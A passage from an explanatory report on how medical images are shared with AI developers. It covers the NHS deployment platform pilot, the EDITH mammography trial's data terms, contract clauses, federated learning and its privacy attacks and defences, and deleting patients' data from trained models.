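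Other breast collections offer similar access. Cambridge's CC-MEDIA database mostly keeps images on site, and *VAI-B* (Cossío, Schurz and colleagues, 2023) describes a Swedish platform for testing breast-imaging AI at several centres. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, from the same project, compared three AI systems. When the researchers set the systems' thresholds using only invasive cancers or only in-situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue), false positive rates ranged from 8.9 per cent below the expected level to 41.8 per cent above it. A screening service therefore needs somewhere to retest tools on its own patients' images, which it can do without giving each developer a copy. OPTIMAM, by contrast, supplies copies to licensed companies and has to rely on their contracts. The European Health Data Space will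 make secure environments the normal means of access from 2029.

### Platforms between hospitals and developers

A secure environment suits research on stored images, but radiologists need results for current patients. A deployment platform sends new images from many hospitals to many AI tools and returns the results. NHS England's *AI Deployment Platform* describes the planned pilot as a "model store" from which hospitals could choose approved products.

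NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Platform Pilot* describes a pilot in two networks of NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, in the East Midlands and the Thames Valley. A router at the trust replaced the patient's identifying details with codes before the image left. The platform sent the coded image to a suitable AI product and collected the result. In live use, the router would then match the result to the patient, since only the trust could reverse the code. In an earlier "shadow" stage, evaluators could compare the AI's results with radiologists' diagnoses, but the results did not affect care.

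This design keeps patients' names from developers and saves hospitals from building a separate connection for every product. NHS England and the health department were jointly responsible for the platform, and the developers were only processors. A developer that trained on the images for its own purposes would therefore have broken data protection law as well as its contract.

The platform was at first to delete images within 30 days, but to keep the AI's findings and the radiologists' verdicts for the whole pilot. It also kept patients' sex, weight, size, locality, smoking status and ethnicity to check how well the products worked for different groups. NHS England considered the data anonymous to itself and the developers because they could not reverse the codes. That seems optimistic, because an unusual combination of those details might identify someone, and software can match chest X-rays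 of the same person. The pilot covered chest X-rays, chest CT scans, X-rays of bones and joints, and MRI scans of the prostate, but not mammograms.

Faculty, the pilot's main contractor, described it in the past tense in *How do we deploy AI tools safely at scale in the NHS* in January 2025, although NHS England edited its public entry for the pilot as late as May 2026. The closest thing to a successor is AIR-SP, a research platform that the UK government announced in *AI to be trialled at unprecedented scale across NHS screening* in September 2025. It is due to connect trusts across the NHS to several AI tools in one cloud system, with research use expected in 2027. The government is spending nearly £6 million on it and expects to save £2 million to £3 million on each multi-site study, so two or three studies would cover the cost if that estimate holds. AIR-SP is meant for trials, not routine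 care, and the government does not describe it as a replacement for the pilot.

A shared platform also makes monitoring easier. Faculty points out that individual trusts often lack the resources to compare an AI tool's results with confirmed diagnoses. One team watching many hospitals could notice sooner that a software update had changed the tool's scores. But a fault or break-in on the platform could affect every connected hospital at once.

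### Data arrangements in the EDITH trial

The government intended AIR-SP to support the EDITH trial first, but EDITH began before AIR-SP's expected launch and uses CIMAR's cloud system. CIMAR also supplied the core of the platform used in the earlier pilot. EDITH sends CIMAR confidential patient information, which the pilot did not do. EDITH's own database leaves out names and contact details.

The arrangements for AI companies' access to data changed during 2026. In May, the University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) promised women, "Your data will not be shared outside the UK", and listed no AI companies among the organisations that would receive data. By late November, the university's *Information for the public* listed the AI providers and DICOM Systems, which supplies some of CIMAR's software. These companies may now view the women's data from abroad to check that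 their products work properly. They may not take it out of CIMAR's system in Britain, keep it or use it for their own purposes.

The change is understandable, since a developer may need to see why its tool failed on a particular mammogram. An engineer in another country can view the files while they stay in Britain, but this is still a form of international sharing, and the trial relies on foreign privacy laws or approved contracts to protect the data. Few women are likely to have joined on the basis of the May version, because recruitment had not started.

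The ban on companies using data for their own purposes covers only their access during the trial. It is unclear whether a company could later apply for the anonymised mammograms that the trial may share with other researchers. Since British law accepts commercial research, the trial team would benefit from clarifying this before it receives the first request.

### What a contract should cover

Where a developer does receive images, the contract has to do most of the work. It should deal with seven subjects.

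| Subject | Useful clause | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No training or product testing without separate written agreement | Another clause lets the developer "improve its services" |
| Retention | Delete images sent for reading within a fixed time, such as 30 days | The limit leaves out backups or de-identified copies |
| Onward transfer | Name every recipient and require approval for new ones | Someone buys the whole developer, so no data appears to move |
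| Re-identification | No attempt to identify patients, including by matching images | The clinic has no way of noticing an attempt |
| Audit | Access to logs and a right to independent inspection | The clinic lacks the time or expertise to inspect anything |
| Deletion | Delete all copies at the end and state what happens to trained models | The clinic has only the developer's word that it complied |
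| Sharing of value | A discount, royalty or guaranteed access to the finished product | In the United States, payment for identifiable images may be an illegal sale |

A developer may change owners after signing a contract with a hospital. Kheiron, which signed the agreement with NHS Grampian, now belongs to DeepHealth, according to the University of Glasgow. A hospital that chose a small London company may therefore end up dealing with a subsidiary of RadNet. A good contract would let the hospital end the agreement and take its images with it when the developer changes owners.

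Contracts also need consistent terms on training and deletion. A developer that may train on images but must delete them when the contract ends can still keep the trained model unless the contract forbids it. Companies that license OPTIMAM from Cancer Research Horizons can normally keep their models. A screening programme that wants something in return could ask for a lower price on the finished tool, which is easier to enforce than a share of profits that the developer calculates itself.

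### Terms for a small dental practice

A national programme can insist on such clauses because a developer has a lot to lose by refusing. In the NHS pilot, bidders had to meet every compulsory requirement on data protection and security to be considered further. Screening contracts can also be large. In September 2026, NHS England gave Netcompany a five-year contract worth more than £215 million to run and update the digital systems for its seven adult screening programmes, which send about 15 million invitations a year (Salivio (2026), in *NHS England awards Netcompany £215m screening deal*).

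A dental practice is one customer among thousands. It usually accepts standard terms online, seldom has a lawyer to read them, and costs the developer only one subscription if it walks away. It also cannot realistically inspect the developer's servers. But it can ask for a few simple promises in writing before it connects its software:

- The developer will not use the practice's radiographs for training or product testing, even after de-identifying them, unless the practice agrees separately.
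- It will delete its copies within 30 days of reading them.
- It will not match them with images from insurers or anyone else.
- It will name the companies that receive the images, and give notice before adding one or changing owner.
- It will confirm deletion when the contract ends, and will not change these promises without the practice's agreement.

In Britain and the European Union, data protection law already requires contracts with data processors to cover instructions, subcontractors, audits, and deletion or return of the data. A dentist there is therefore partly asking the developer to spell out its existing duties. The first promise matters most because those duties may no longer apply once the images are anonymous.

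If the developer refuses, the practice can look for a product that runs on the practice's own computers and whose terms forbid extracting copies. Dental associations could make developers more likely to agree by negotiating one set of terms for all their members. Waiting is also reasonable, since evidence that dental AI makes patients healthier is still limited.

### Federated learning

Hospitals that do not want to share images for training can use federated learning. A central server sends the same model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own images and returns the updated parameters. The server averages the parameters and sends out the new version, repeating this until the model stops improving.

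The standard method, federated averaging, gives each hospital a weight according to how many images it has:

*w* = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) *w*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the set of parameters from hospital *k*, *n*ₖ is its number of images, and *n* is the total number of images. Suppose three hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 mammograms, and after training, one parameter is 0.2 at the first, 0.4 at the second and 0.8 at the third. The new value is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.32. The smallest hospital has little influence, even if the model performs worst on its patients' images.

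In *Federated Learning for Breast Density Classification*, Roth and colleagues (2020) trained a model across seven institutions with different machines and patients to classify breast density rather than detect cancer. It performed 6.3 per cent better on average than models that each institution trained alone. On other institutions' mammograms, the relative improvement was 45.8 per cent.

Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Federated vs Local vs Central Deep Learning of Tooth Segmentation on Panoramic Radiographs*, used 4,177 radiographs from nine centres to train a model that outlines teeth. Federated training gave better results than training on one centre's images alone at eight of the nine centres, usually by a wide margin. The exception was the centre with the most radiographs, so the centre whose data would help the others most may have the least reason to join. Training on all the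 images in one place was more accurate than federated training.

Federated learning trains a model without moving images out of the hospital or dental practice. It leaves open the question of permission, because a company can still train a commercial product on a woman's mammogram without her knowledge. Small dental practices would also need computers able to train a model and someone to run them, so dental chains and universities are more likely to take part.

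### Attacks on shared updates

Aaron Mintz, a radiologist and medical director of the data company Flywheel, argues in Fierce Healthcare's *The keys to improving breast cancer AI are in your hospital PACS* that federated learning "is considered secure by design" because it avoids sharing patient data. The radiologist Michail Klontzas, however, warns in RSNA's *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora’s Box of Privacy-Related Risks* against treating such methods as a cure-all.

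The weakness is that each hospital calculates its update from patients' images, so the update contains information about them. An attacker who runs the server can start with an image of random noise, *x*′, and calculate the update *g*(*x*′) that it would have produced. The attacker then alters the image repeatedly to bring this closer to the real update *g*, by minimising

‖*g*(*x*′) − *g*‖²

If the two updates become nearly identical, the invented image may resemble the patient's. The attack is easiest when an update comes from a single image and harder when the update combines many.

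Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) tried this on a model that turns MRI scans of the brain into synthetic CT scans. They had data from 102 patients at five centres, four of which took part in training. Even with one image per update, the attack recovered only rough outlines of the anatomy. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the recovered images scored at most 0.16.

Membership inference worked far better. The attacker compared each centre's updates with a patient's scans and could tell whether the centre had trained on those scans, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. This is close to a worst case, because the attacker controlled the server and already had the original scans. The result is also for brain scans, and the risk could differ for mammograms or dental radiographs.

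Secure aggregation is the main defence. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number. One hospital adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If two hospitals have updates of 3 and 5 and their secret number is 100, they send 103 and −95. The server can add these to get the total, 8, but cannot recover either original value. With only two hospitals, however, each can work out the other's update by subtracting its own from the total.

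In Raggio and colleagues' test, this defence cut the attack's AUC to between 0.23 and 0.56 without making the synthetic scans worse. They describe the results as near random, but 0.23 is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. An attacker who knew that the answers tended to be wrong could reverse them and reach 0.77. The low score may be due to chance in a small sample, but a larger test is needed to check. Secure aggregation also does not protect the finished model, which needs a separate defence such as differential privacy.

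Hospitals that train a model together also have to guard against one another. When Raggio and colleagues replaced one centre's training data with noise, the usual averaging of the centres' parameters made the shared model useless. Taking the median instead restored nearly normal performance in most cases, because one extreme value barely moves a median. But the server normally has to see each centre's parameters to find the median, and secure aggregation hides them, so hospitals may have to choose between guarding against the server and guarding against one another.

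### Deleting images and their influence

A patient who changes her mind can ask for her data to be deleted, but the outcome depends on how the data has already been used. In EDITH, if a woman opts out before her mammogram, AI does not read it. If she opts out afterwards, the researchers delete her data before they analyse the results, but they cannot undo a reading that has already happened. Once they have published the results, they keep her data so that others can check them.

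If a patient asks for her records to be deleted from training data, a hospital that holds the key linking her code to her identity can tell the developer which records to delete, along with any backups and edited copies. Without the key, the request may be impossible to carry out. European law gives patients a right to erasure, but makes an exception where deletion would seriously harm scientific research.

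A patient's influence on a finished model is harder to remove than her stored data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a way to avoid retraining the whole model. The developer divides the patients into groups, trains a smaller model on each group and combines the models' answers. If one patient withdraws, only her group's model needs retraining. With 20 equal groups, this takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining every model.

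The saving shrinks quickly as more people withdraw. If *k* people leave at random from *S* groups, the expected share of models that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᵏ

If the data are divided into 20 groups, with a separate model trained on each, 50 withdrawals spread at random would affect an average of 92 per cent of the groups. A developer could save up withdrawal requests and retrain once for each new release, which regulators require it to test anyway. Dividing the data also has a medical drawback. If a collection contains 200 examples of a rare cancer, each of the 20 models would be trained on only about 10.

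Methods faster than retraining adjust the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the patient's data, but they are difficult to verify. A membership inference test can show that a known attack no longer works, but the developer would have to check the result for each person who asked for their data to be removed, not just the average.

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models built with personal data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos. In 2022 the commission required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data the company had collected from children without parents' permission. It imposed a similar order on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over face recognition in its shops, but none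 of these cases involved medical images.

Such orders stop a company from profiting from data it should not have had. They offer little to patients whose images a clinic shared lawfully, and such sharing accounts for most of the reuse that American law allows. The European Data Protection Board accepts that a regulator may order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model, but only if deletion is proportionate. Deleting a screening tool overnight could leave a hospital without enough radiologists to read that week's mammograms. A regulator could instead give the developer a deadline to replace the tool with a version trained without the unlawfully used images.
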